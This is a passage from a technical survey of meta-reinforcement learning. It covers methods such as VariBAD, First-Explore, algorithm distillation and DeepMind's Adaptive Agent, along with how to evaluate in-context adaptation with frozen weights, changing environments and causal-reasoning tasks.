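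E[ log p(whole lifetime | m) ] − KL( qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁ ),

with m drawn from the current belief qₜ. The first term is high when the decoder predicts the states and rewards well, including those after step t. Training can use these later events because it has the complete recording. The second term measures how far the new belief has moved from the previous one, so it penalises changes that don't improve the predictions. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on total reward. At test time, only the encoder and the policy run, and no weights change.

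Zintgraf and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 squares with a hidden goal. The agent earned 1 for each step on the goal and lost 0.1 for each step elsewhere, and every trial lasted 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal policy sweeps the possible squares without retracing its path and matches an oracle from the second trial on. Posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to whole environments, picks one possible goal, walks straight there, then picks another. It crosses some squares repeatedly and needs six trials to match the oracle. VariBAD matched the oracle from the third trial on.

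The decoder lets a researcher inspect the belief. As the agent crossed empty squares, the predicted chance of reward there fell to zero, and when it found the goal, the spread of q(m) collapsed. This shows what information the encoder holds, but doesn't prove that the policy uses all of it.

Without the decoder and its loss, VariBAD reduces to RL². The decoder lets the encoder learn from predicting every observed state and reward, even when rewards are rare. On simulated walking and running tasks, both methods adapted within the first trial, but RL² learned more slowly and less stably, and it got less reward on a task where the agent had to discover whether to run forwards or backwards. Zintgraf and colleagues expect problems on tasks outside the training distribution, because the encoder may form a wrong belief and the policy may receive beliefs that did not occur in training.

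### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

An explicit belief doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to explore. RL² and VariBAD both train a single policy on lifetime reward, so both risk the failure described in the previous section, in which training suppresses exploration before the agent can use what it finds.

The Ray Maze of Norman and Clune makes this easy to calculate. The agent has four trials in a maze with three visible reward locations. Each location gives +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The value stays the same throughout the lifetime, and only the first location visited in a trial counts. The best policy tries one location and returns to it if it paid. If it did not, the policy tries a second, and after two failures it stays away from all of them. Its expected total is

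0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−1 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.7) = 0.64.

Suppose an untrained agent tries one location. If the reward there is positive, the agent returns with probability p in each later trial; otherwise it stays away. Its expected total reward is 0.9p − 0.4, so until it learns to return with a probability above 0.44, it does better by never visiting a location. In all five training runs, RL² and VariBAD both ended up spinning on the spot, with a total reward of zero.

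Norman and Clune avoid this by training two policies, in a method called First-Explore:

1. The exploring policy plays a trial, with its earlier trials on the same task in its context.
2. The exploiting policy reads the record of those explorations and plays one trial for reward.
3. Training makes the exploiting policy's actions more likely if its trial matched or beat its best earlier one on this task. It makes the exploring policy's actions more likely if the exploiting trial that followed beat all earlier ones.
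4. After training, the builder tries different numbers of exploring trials, k, on new tasks and keeps the k that gives the highest total reward.

The reward the exploring policy collects does not count, so a trial that earns little reward can still be good. The two policies share a transformer and differ only in its last layer.

The average rewards per lifetime, including the cost of exploring, were:

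| Tasks | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a safe arm, 100 pulls | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – | 5.2 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms, ten trials | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Ray Maze, four trials | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

HyperX extends VariBAD with a bonus for visiting new states, and the bonus fades out during training. Norman and Clune left both methods out of the bandit comparison because they could not get either to work well there, even when exploring did not require giving up reward.

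In the Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent sees only its coordinates, and hidden objects give rewards between −4 and 2. The first visit to an object gives −1 on average. Only a third of the objects are worth returning to, and these give 1 on average, so it takes more than three later trials to make up for the initial loss from exploring. When Norman and Clune removed the negative rewards, the other methods moved around and earned reasonable totals, which supports Norman and Clune's explanation. But First-Explore also outperformed them in that easier version. It uses a different network and training rule from the other methods, so the comparison does not show how much of its lead comes from separating the policies.

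The separation also has drawbacks. The exploring policy gets credit only for the exploiting trial that comes straight after, so training does not reward exploration that helps only after a second exploring trial. The agent also switches after k trials, whatever it has found. Norman and Clune warn that the exploring policy could be unsafe on a physical robot because it does not avoid negative rewards. First-Explore suits tasks where exploring sacrifices reward at first. When exploring sacrifices little reward, a single policy is simpler and can adjust how much it explores based on what it finds.

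### Imitating another learner's history

The copied Gittins policy suggested another way around the difficulty of finding an algorithm by reinforcement learning: take an algorithm that already works and train a network to imitate it. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, do this with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms:

1. Train a separate agent from scratch on each of many tasks, and save every observation, action and reward, from its first clumsy trials to its last.
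2. Cut out stretches of these histories that span several trials.
3. Train a transformer to predict each action from the part of the stretch before it.

The loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ( aₜ | earlier observations, actions and rewards, oₜ ),

summed over all steps and histories. The source agents improve as their histories go on. To predict the next action well, the transformer therefore has to infer from the context how good the source agent already is, and what it would do after learning a little more. At test time the transformer starts with an empty context, which fills with its own trials, and its predictions become a better policy.

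The training data must show performance improving over time. As a control, Laskin and colleagues trained the same network only on expert play, and it failed to learn new tasks in most environments. The context must also be long enough to include the improvement. In a dark grid with an invisible goal, near-optimal learning required a context of two to four trials.

The training data contained 2,000 histories for each grid task and 4,000 for a 3D water maze with a hidden platform. The distilled agent eventually scored as well as RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in the water maze. In one grid task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. It did nearly as well as possible, although its training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door locations.

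A transformer trained to imitate a learning algorithm can learn faster than the algorithm itself. The source algorithms ran many copies of an agent in parallel and pooled their experience, so the record of any one copy shows rapid improvement. A transformer trained on such records has to match that speed without the other copies' experience, using only its own trials and what it has learned about the task distribution. Laskin and colleagues also got a faster learner from a single-copy source by training on only every tenth trial of its history. The source algorithms still finished with slightly higher scores.

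### Predicting the best action

Algorithm distillation copies the steps by which an agent improves. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, skip those steps and train a transformer to predict the best action directly. Each training example for their decision-pretrained transformer consists of a set D of interactions from one task, a query state s, and the best action a* in that state. The loss is

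L(θ) = − Σⱼ log p_θ( a* | s, Dⱼ ),

where Dⱼ contains the first j interactions. These can come from random play and need not show any improvement. The theoretical framework in *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) separates the two ingredients: one algorithm collects the context and an expert supplies the action to predict. In algorithm distillation, a single learner does both jobs.

On a new task, the context starts empty. The agent samples each action from its predicted distribution and adds the result to the context. This sampling makes it explore, even though nobody trained it to. In the two-armed bandit from the first section, the probability that arm A is the good arm is 0.9 after one win on A. A perfectly trained network outputs the probability that each action is the best one, so it gives 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Sampling from these probabilities, which is called Thompson sampling,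 means the agent still tries B 10% of the time.

Lee and colleagues prove this equivalence in general, with a small change to the training procedure for tasks with several steps. The proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly and that whoever collected the context chose actions using only what they had observed about the task. On five-armed bandits, the trained network's regret over 500 pulls was about the same as that of Thompson sampling and UCB.

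The equivalence also means that the trained agent can do worse than other strategies. On the second pull of the two-armed game, sampling picks the good arm with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while always pulling the likelier arm does so with probability 0.9. The difference is much larger in the eleven-armed bandit. The informative arm never pays best, so a perfect predictor of the best action gives it probability zero and never pulls it. The agent would search the other ten arms and earn 11 on average, compared with 20.55 for an agent that pulls the informative arm first. Training on the best action therefore produces exploration, but not the kind where an agent deliberately chooses an inferior action for what it reveals.

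The agent can still do much better than the data in its context. Lee and colleagues tested it in a dark room of 100 squares, with goals it had never seen in training. Given records of random play that had earned 1.1 on average, it earned 61.5. In a separate bandit experiment, the arms' payouts shared a hidden structure, so each pull also gave evidence about other arms. Thompson sampling had collected the training contexts without using this structure, but the transformer learned to use it. It had much less regret than Thompson sampling and came close to an algorithm that was given the structure in advance. It could learn this because its training labels were the true best arms, not the arms chosen in the context.

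The method's main drawback is that producing those labels requires a solution to every training task. The solutions don't have to be perfect. When Lee and colleagues replaced the optimal actions with those of agents trained separately on each of 80 tasks, the resulting model performed about as well. It also beat algorithm distillation trained on the same data.

### Learning values in context

Many existing datasets contain neither complete learning histories nor best-action labels. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim to use such data by estimating how much reward follows from each action. An agent with these estimates can combine the good parts of different mediocre attempts.

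They first train an encoder to compress short stretches of experience into vectors that help predict the next state and reward. A sequence of these vectors, β, replaces the raw history in the context. A transformer then has three outputs: Q(s, a; β), the value of an action; V(s; β), the value of a state; and the policy. Training moves Q towards

r + γV(s′; β),

the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It fits V to Q, but penalises errors more when V is too low. Suppose the data contain two equally common actions in a state, one with value 0 and one with value 1. An ordinary fit gives V = 0.5. If the errors from underestimating count nine times as much, V becomes 0.9, close to the value of the better action. Finally, the policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose Q exceeds V.

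Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier methods, especially with data from poor policies. However, the same β appears on both sides of their equation, so the value of an action leaves out what the action would add to the context. By the argument about the span of the return, this training gives the agent no reason to give up reward to explore, though the agent may make good use of whatever information it gets.

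### Agents with longer memories

Other work returns to reinforcement learning over whole lifetimes and gives the agent a longer memory. Run and Ding include AMAGO, a transformer agent trained on long sequences, in this group. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models across trials. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which in a standard transformer grows with the square of the history's length.

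Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, combine two memories to reduce it. Within a trial, a small network M stores the history in its own parameters. At each step the agent computes two vectors from the latest input, k and v, and changes M so that it predicts v from k more accurately:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − η∇ ½‖ M(k) − v ‖²,

where ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest and η sets the size of the step. M starts afresh in every trial. Across trials, the agent keeps one summary vector per trial and retrieves the relevant ones.

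This agent takes gradient steps on M at test time, so whether its weights are frozen depends on whether M counts as a weight. M works like the hidden state of a recurrent network, because it depends only on the history and changes by a fixed rule learned in meta-training. The other parameters, including those that compute k and v, don't change. Anyone who reports a frozen evaluation of such an agent should state which parameters stayed frozen.

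METTA has some of the strongest recent results on unfamiliar kinds of task. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it succeeded more than half the time on types of task absent from training and beat the other methods by up to about 40%. In mazes with a reward only at the goal, it visited 45% of the reachable area, compared with 33% and 25% for two transformer agents, and repeated its earlier paths less often. Najar and colleagues ran the rival methods with default settings and kept the training budget low, so more training or tuning could change the ranking.

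They also switched off the updates to M and kept the summaries. Performance dropped sharply in the mazes but hardly changed on the ten-task version of Meta-World, where the agent can see the goal and mainly has to recognise the type of task. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without updates did much worse in the first trial and had not caught up after 25 trials.

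## Running the evaluation with weights frozen

During training, an agent's reward can rise because its weights improve, because it adapts within each lifetime, or both. A frozen evaluation removes the first cause. The basic procedure is short:

```
save a copy of the weights and set the learning rate to zero
for each task held out of training:
    repeat with several random seeds:
        set the internal state to its starting value
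        for each trial:
            reset the environment but keep the internal state
            let the agent act, and record the reward at every step
check that the weights still match the saved copy
plot reward against trial number
```

How the results are plotted matters as much as freezing the weights. An agent that was good from the start can have a high average over the lifetime, so only a rise in performance from early trials to late ones shows a change. If the agent can find the answer within its first trial, performance will be flat when plotted by trial, and the rise will appear only when it is plotted by step.

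An experimenter can run lifetimes of a fixed length and plot the reward in each trial, or run separate lifetimes of one, two, three or more trials and plot only the reward in the last trial of each. The last-trial plot shows how well the agent does after a given amount of practice, but it leaves out any reward the agent gave up in earlier trials. Anyone who uses it should also report the total reward.

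### What can break the freeze unnoticed

A learning rate of zero stops gradient updates, but other things can still change during a test. Whatever the agent changes has to count as internal state, and the experimenter has to wipe it at the end of the lifetime. Common leaks include:

- **Normalisation statistics.** Many agents rescale their inputs using a running average and spread. If these keep updating, the same weights and the same context can produce different actions later in the test. The optimiser doesn't control these numbers, so they need saving and restoring separately.
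- **Shared memories.** A retrieval database or a file of notes can carry discoveries from one task to the next. This may be intended, but then the lifetime spans all those tasks, and the report of the test should say so.
- **A person editing the prompt.** If somebody reads a failed trial and rewords the instructions before the next one, the improvement includes what that person learned. The remedy is to fix the template in advance and log every input.
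- **Incomplete resets.** If a door that the agent opened in the first trial is still open in the second, the second trial is easier.

One easy check is to run the test tasks in two different orders, giving each task the same random seed both times. If nothing leaks between tasks, every task gets the same score in both runs. This check does not catch leaks between trials of the same task, such as the open door.

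### Controls and what each rules out

Wiping the internal state between trials shows whether the improvement depends on something the agent carried over. If the trials are otherwise identical, a wiped agent should score the same in the fifth trial as in the first. If it scores higher, either the later trials are easier or the wipe was incomplete.

However, wiping an agent's memory doesn't show whether it uses evidence or follows a routine. The agent from the first section that alternates between two actions also needs memory to know which action comes next. Swapping in a different history, the decisive test from the first section, can distinguish the two kinds of agent. The substitute history should come from a task with a different answer, have the same length and format, and end at the same trial number. An agent that uses evidence should then do worse.

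The memoryless agent and the oracle from the section on choosing tasks provide reference points for interpreting the scores, and a random agent shows how much reward an agent can get without skill.

The scores below are invented. Each agent gets five trials in a maze. In every trial, a random agent scores 10, a trained memoryless agent scores 30 and an oracle scores 90.

| Agent | Trial 1 | Trial 5 | Trial 5, state wiped | Trial 5, history from another maze |
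|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 80 | 30 | 15 |
| Q | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| R | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| S | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| T | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Agent P learns at test time. Its gain disappears when its state does, and another maze's history sends it to the wrong exit.

Agent Q needs a history, but the history can come from any maze, so the agent hasn't learned where the exit is in this one. It may be following a schedule, or it may have learned something true of every maze, such as how far one step takes it.

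Agent R improves even without its memory, so the experimenter should look for a leak or an incomplete reset before claiming anything about the agent.

Agent S may find the exit within a single trial, which a plot by step would show, or it may have known the exit from the start. Agent T does not adapt. The oracle scored 90, so knowing the exit would have helped, and the failure lies with the agent. If the oracle had also scored 30, the problem would have been in the tasks.

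A flat curve can also be misleading, because an agent that already knows how the task works has nothing left to learn. In Alchemy, the potion game from the section on choosing tasks, Wang, King and colleagues gave one agent the true chemistry, and it used no fewer potions in the last trial than in the first.

In the version without graphics, they also trained an agent to predict the types of stones and potions present and the current chemistry, alongside its usual objective. At test time this agent received no extra information, yet it approached the ideal observer's score and used fewer potions by the last trial. The original agents had done about as well as random potion use, but this result shows that the test could be passed.

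### A large-scale example: the Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, January 2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA. AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees through a first-person camera. Each task combines a terrain, some objects and a goal, such as holding a black cube. The agent earns reward for every frame in which the goal is met, so it earns more by solving the task sooner.

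The agent usually has to discover a set of "production rules". Each rule has a condition, for example that a yellow sphere is near a black cube. When the condition holds, those objects vanish and others may appear. The game can show a rule, hide part of it or hide all of it. In a typical task, the agent must trigger between one and four rules in sequence to create the objects that the goal requires. Other rules are dead ends that can destroy something it needs. There are at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

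A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 of the agent's steps. The world then resets to its starting layout, except for the direction the agent faces. The hidden rules stay the same, and the agent keeps its memory from one trial to the next. Bauer and colleagues wipe that memory only at the end of a lifetime, which they call an "episode".

AdA follows the RL² recipe on a much larger scale. Its memory is a transformer that can draw on about 1,800 past steps, enough for six of the longest trials. AdA's inputs include the last action, the goal, any visible rules, the number of trials left and the reward from the previous step, whereas DeepMind's 2021 XLand agent did not observe reward. AdA may not rely on its reward, though, since it can also see what happens when it brings two objects together.

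The version of AdA trained to play alone had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. Each training lifetime had one to six trials. A curriculum favoured tasks where the agent still predicted future reward poorly in the last trial. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to match a smaller, previously trained agent. Training took about five weeks, including one week for the smaller agent.

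### How AdA scored

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with combinations of goals and rules that were absent from training. They ran lifetimes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and scored the last trial of each. They divided the reward by the best reward achieved by a separate copy of AdA that was fine-tuned on the test tasks. They averaged 50 runs for each task and lifetime length because single runs vary a lot by chance.

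With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. The gain was especially large from one trial to two. AdA kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never trained with more than six. With only one trial, it matched an agent trained solely on one-trial lifetimes, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

In one hand-written task, the agent must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the objects needed to make it. In lifetimes of one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and either made the cube or destroyed the objects it needed. With more trials, it collected the right objects more directly, and by the eighth its score was close to the fine-tuned copy's.

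The design nearly includes the memory-wiping control. A one-trial lifetime starts from the same layout as an eighth trial, but with an empty memory. The only other difference is that the input gives the number of trials left, which seems not to matter, since AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial ahead of it or eight. This also means AdA did not give up reward to explore when it had more trials in which to benefit. Bauer and colleagues say this may be the best policy for these tasks, or training may have discouraged giving up early reward by discounting later rewards.

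They did not substitute histories from other tasks, but they did have an expert control AdA's body in the first trial while AdA received the observations as usual. From the second trial on, AdA scored higher than it did without the demonstration, though lower than the expert. In one task where the goal was a yellow cube, AdA tended to walk to a black one, but after a human demonstration it went to the yellow one. The content of the history therefore affected what AdA did, at least when that content was better than AdA's own experience.

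### The comparison with people

One hundred people played 30 hand-written tasks after practising on 23 others. Because people remember tasks they have already played, each player was given each task only once, with a lifetime of one, two, three, five or eight trials. People and AdA both scored higher with more trials, and AdA's improvement was at least as steep on most tasks. People could solve some tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to push two others together. People did not solve a task that involved handling many small objects on a high plateau, but AdA did.

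The comparison has several weaknesses. Players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, but they also saw a sharper picture than AdA and had unlimited time to read the rules before each trial. More importantly, Bauer and colleagues chose the training settings of their best agent by how well candidates adapted on these same 30 tasks. The weights were not trained on the tasks, but the tasks influenced which weights were used in the comparison. The 1,000 generated tasks are therefore the cleaner test. "Human-timescale" refers only to the number of trials at test time. Training took 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play even at 30 steps a second.

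### What AdA's adaptation depended on

Bauer and colleagues trained smaller sets of agents to see what mattered:

| What they varied | Values | Effect on last-trial scores |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Plain recurrent, recurrent with attention, transformer | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt; adding attention recovered most of the transformer's score |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer was better, especially with more trials |
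| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters | Larger was better, especially with more trials |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | More was better, especially for the larger of two models |
| Choice of training tasks | Uniform or by curriculum | Both curricula did much better than uniform choice |

Scores kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though a whole lifetime of five trials lasts at most 1,500 steps and already fitted in the memory. Among transformers trained with equal computation, the best had about 57 million parameters, because larger ones could train for fewer steps.

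The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. When every task took place in the same empty room, transformers with more than 42 million parameters did worse, but on varied terrain performance kept improving up to at least 75 million. The two sets of agents learned from different teachers, though, so the terrain may not explain the whole difference. Most of these comparisons used one training run per setting. Five repeat runs of one version differed little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score.

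AdA is now a historical example. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) count it among the agents that generalise further beyond their training tasks than RL² and its contemporaries did, and say the reason is still unknown. Other researchers have since built XLand-MiniGrid, a family of faster environments, and XLand-100B, a large dataset of learning histories. In AdA's own tests, the hidden rules never changed during a lifetime, a gap that later work has tried to fill.

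### Longer lifetimes and unfamiliar tasks

A frozen evaluation on tasks like those in training shows that the agent adapts under familiar conditions. Stress tests vary those conditions one at a time. The simplest uses a longer lifetime than any in training. AdA kept improving up to 13 trials but no further. When Bauer and colleagues trained a version on up to 24 trials, it scored considerably higher in later trials, and higher still when its memory covered four times as many steps. That version kept adapting in lifetimes of more than 30 minutes. Extending the memory without lengthening the training lifetimes did not help, so the agent was limited by how it had learned to use its memory as well as by the memory's size.

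Moeini and colleagues describe a hypothesis that the early agents may identify the training task most similar to the new one and then act as if they were in that task. Such an agent could pass every control in the table above. Detecting this requires tasks outside the training range, where the solution to the most similar training task fails. Algorithm distillation passed such a test. Laskin and colleagues built bandits on which policies that were optimal for the training tasks do badly, and the frozen agent's regret was still nearly as low as that of standard bandit algorithms.

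AdA failed the task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which had almost never come up in its training. A human demonstration did not help.

### When the facts change midway

An agent that succeeds on new tasks may still fail when its current task changes. Run and Ding point out that a new task starts with an empty history, whereas a change midway leaves the agent with a partly wrong one. If the experimenter clears the history at the change, the test no longer measures whether the agent can stop trusting old evidence.

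The two-armed slot machine from the first section shows how serious this can be. The arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and this time the probabilities swap without notice after 100 of 200 pulls. The agent that counts all its results is the best possible when nothing changes. By the swap, its count is about 80 in favour of the old arm. Each later pull lowers the count by an average of 0.8, so the count takes about another 100 pulls to return to zero. A cruder agent looks only at its last result, staying after a win and switching after a loss. It picks the better arm 90% of the time and returns to that rate on the second pull after the swap.

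| Expected total in 200 pulls | Counts every result | Uses only the last result | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 179 | 164 | 100 |
| Swap after pull 100 | 102 | 163 | 100 |
| Swap after pull 190 | 171 | 163 | 100 |

The last row illustrates Run and Ding's argument that average return is not enough. The counting agent comes out ahead on return, yet it almost never tries the better arm in the ten pulls after the swap. Total return depends on when the change happens and doesn't show whether the agent recovered, so Run and Ding propose measuring the response to the change directly.

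Dynamic regret compares the agent with an oracle that always follows the best policy for the current facts:

Regret = Σₜ [ V*ₜ(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ) ],

where V*ₜ(sₜ) is the value of the oracle's policy in the current state and Vₜ(sₜ) is the value of the agent's. On the slot machine, this is just the expected reward lost at each pull. With the swap after pull 100, the counting agent's regret is 78, the cruder agent's is 17 and the memoryless agent's is 80.

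Recovery time is the number of steps after the change until the agent's average reward over a short window reaches a chosen fraction of the oracle's. With a target of 90%, the cruder agent recovers almost at once and the counting agent needs more than 100 pulls. With a target of 95%, the cruder agent never recovers, but it didn't reach that level before the swap either. Recovery time should therefore appear beside the agent's score before the change.

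Stale-context sensitivity measures the harm done by old evidence:

S = J(valid history) − J(valid history plus stale history).

Suppose the counting agent has seen ten results since the swap. Given only those ten, it almost always picks the better arm, and its expected reward on the next pull is 0.9. With the hundred earlier results added, the expected reward drops to about 0.1, so S is 0.8. For the cruder agent, S is zero.

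To measure S on a trained network, Run and Ding recommend testing the agent from the same state with four histories: none, valid evidence only, valid plus stale evidence, and the full record cut off at the moment of change. The second and third histories should differ only in the stale material. The stale material should have been good advice before the change, such as a record of high-scoring trials, because weak evidence is too easy to ignore. If the agent does well with the cut-off record but badly with the full one, it can act on current evidence but fails to notice which evidence is current.

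Old evidence can become useful again. An agent that keeps only recent results will pass every test in which the facts change only once, but it will have to relearn the original facts if they return. Run and Ding therefore suggest a schedule that replaces the first set of facts with a second and later restores the first. This agent loses little on such a schedule because the slot machine is easy to relearn. In a large maze, it would lose much more by forgetting the first layout.

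A recent benchmark applies some of these ideas to language-model agents. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, built 18 simulated applications, each with a sequence of 16 to 32 tasks that depend on the same hidden facts. Between one and three times per sequence, some of those facts change without notice. Each agent goes through the sequence twice, once with its saved notes and searchable history kept from task to task and once with both wiped. In the terms used here, the lifetime is the whole sequence in the first case and a single task in the second. Scores run from 0 to 100:

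| Model | Experience wiped | Experience kept | Experience kept, first task after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8 | 74.0 | 39.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.2 | 74.1 | 39.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 25.7 | 72.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Keeping experience between tasks raised the score by more than 40 points for the stronger models. The benchmark's budgets increase this benefit because they are too small for an agent to rediscover everything in each task. The applications also keep their state from task to task, so the runs with and without retained experience can diverge for reasons other than memory. Scores were much lower on the first task after a change, though this may be partly because those tasks were harder.

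Huang and colleagues also read the agents' notes, which reveals failures that don't show up in task scores. If a folder moves, for instance, an agent may find the new location and finish its task but leave the old path in its notes. After the first affected task, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of the information the change required.

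## Testing whether the agent seeks information

A frozen agent can pass every test in the previous section without seeking information. For instance, an agent that only tries to win the two-armed game from the first section collects good evidence by accident. Testing whether an agent seeks information requires tasks in which its choices determine how much it learns but earn no direct reward.

### Investigate first, then answer once

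The usual design splits each lifetime into two phases. The agent first investigates for a few steps without any reward. It then answers a single question, and its reward depends on the answer. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, write the goal of such an agent in roughly this form:

J = E_task [ E( V(C; task) ) ],

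where C is the history that the agent collects while investigating, and V is the reward it can then expect. An action in the first phase can raise J only through what it adds to C. Liu and colleagues allow several scored trials after the investigation. A single question is a stricter test, because the agent can't go on learning while it is earning its score.

Since investigating doesn't reduce the agent's reward in this design, a good result doesn't show that the agent would give up reward to learn something. First-Explore, described in the section on training, also separates the two activities, but any reward lost by exploring lowers its final score.

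An early test let the agent decide when to stop investigating. In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent agent four identical-looking blocks with random masses. The agent could poke the blocks and watch them move, and at any step it could name the heaviest and end the lifetime. In a second task, it had to knock over a tower of five blocks, some glued together, and report how many separate pieces there were. After training the agent, Denil and colleagues shortened the time between its actions, to as little as a tenth of the original. Over most of that range, the agent took more steps but answered after about the same amount of real time, and its accuracy fell only slightly. So it had learned to wait until the tower's fall revealed the answer, rather than for a fixed number of steps.

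### Causal graphs with a hidden variable

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied the two-phase design to cause and effect. Each lifetime has its own causal graph of five variables. Each arrow in the graph runs from a cause to its effect and has a weight of 1 or −1. A variable's value is the weighted sum of its direct causes, or "parents", plus a little random noise. One variable is always hidden from the agent. It has no parents but may influence several other variables.

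A lifetime has five steps. In each of the first four, the agent picks one of the four visible variables, which sets that variable to 5 in the main version of the task. The agent then sees the values of all the visible variables. At the fifth step, the quiz, the environment sets a random visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one. The agent then picks a variable and receives its value as the reward. Suppose A lowers B, and B raises C. Setting A to 5 sends B and C to about −5. If the quiz sets A to −5, B and C rise to about 5, and the agent should pick one of them.

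The agent was an LSTM trained by the RL² recipe. Dasgupta and colleagues chose 12 of the 59,049 possible graphs at random and held them out of training, along with every graph that differs from one of them only in the labels of its variables. This gave 408 test graphs. They set the learning rate to zero for the test, ran every test graph with each of the four possible quiz variables, and averaged the results over eight trained copies of each agent.

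Picking at random in the quiz scores −1.25 on average, because one variable in four is at −5 and the others average 0. An agent that only avoids the variable at −5 scores 0 on average. Of two agents tested without memory, the one that ignored its input scored −1.247, and the one that saw which variable was set to −5 scored 0.080. A score well above 0 therefore requires information from the first four steps.

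### Three kinds of data

Watching and intervening can give different answers. Dasgupta and colleagues use the example of exercise and heart health, which may be correlated partly because age affects both. Age is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. If nobody has recorded age, observation alone often cannot show how exercise affects heart health. Making people exercise can, because their age then no longer affects how much they exercise.

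The three experiments differ in what happens when the agent picks a variable in the first phase:

| Experiment | Effect of picking a variable | Agent did better than | Where the advantage appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Shows a case in which the variable happened to be 5 | The best possible player who knows only the correlations | Quiz variable has a parent |
| Interventional | Sets the variable to 5 | The observational agent | A hidden common cause links the quiz variable to another |
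| Counterfactual | Sets the variable to 5, and the quiz reuses the random noise of the last step | The interventional agent | Several variables tie for the highest average |

In the observational experiment, the correlation-based player had every statistical relationship exactly right but treated each one as a causal effect. For example, if B raises A, it predicted a low B whenever the quiz set A to −5, even though setting A from outside does not change B. The trained agent avoided this mistake often enough to score significantly higher. Agents that saw only ordinary samples did worse than the agent that could choose its cases, though they improved with four times as many samples.

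In the counterfactual quiz, the agent has to say which variable would have been highest at the fourth step if a different variable had been set and the noise had stayed the same. The graph alone is enough to answer this unless it leaves a tie, in which case the agent has to work out the noise from what it saw at that step.

Across all test graphs, the interventional agent did only marginally better than the observational one, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). In confounded cases, where observation alone fails, it did clearly better (p = 0.00001). This suggests that the advantage came from the interventions, because a network that had simply trained better would probably have done better on all the graphs.

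### Chosen interventions against random ones

These results don't show whether the agent chose its interventions well, so Dasgupta and colleagues trained a second set of agents whose choices in the first phase were random. In all three experiments, the agents that chose for themselves earned significantly more reward. The same held for interventional agents on graphs with six variables and on graphs with quadratic effects.

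Much of this gap could arise because a random agent often picks the same variable more than once. Four random picks cover an average of only 2.73 of the four visible variables, and they cover all four just 9% of the time. In 32% of lifetimes, a random agent never sets the variable that the quiz will set. An agent that sets each variable once, in any order, always covers that variable.

Such a sweep also makes the interventional quiz easy. In the main experiments all effects are linear, so the variable that was lowest when A was 5 will be highest when A is −5. An agent could remember four outcomes and look up the right one without working out the graph. This would also work in confounded cases, because the outcome of an intervention already excludes the hidden cause's influence. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that their agents make "tailored, non-random choices", but the comparison supports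 only "non-random", because a fixed sweep is also non-random and isn't tailored.

Two more controls would settle whether the agent's later picks depend on its earlier results. One is an agent trained with a fixed sweep. The other replays, on each test graph, the picks the trained agent made on a different graph. If scores fall under replay, the later picks depended on earlier results, and if scores stay the same, the agent follows a routine.

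For their random control, Denil and colleagues kept the trained agent but replaced each of its pokes with a random one, leaving it to decide when to answer and what to say. The agent became less accurate in both tasks. This control tests the same agent, but the random pokes produce histories unlike those in its training, and that alone could lower its accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues instead trained separate random agents, which had experience with random data but were different networks. Running both controls would show whether their results agree.

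### Yoked controls

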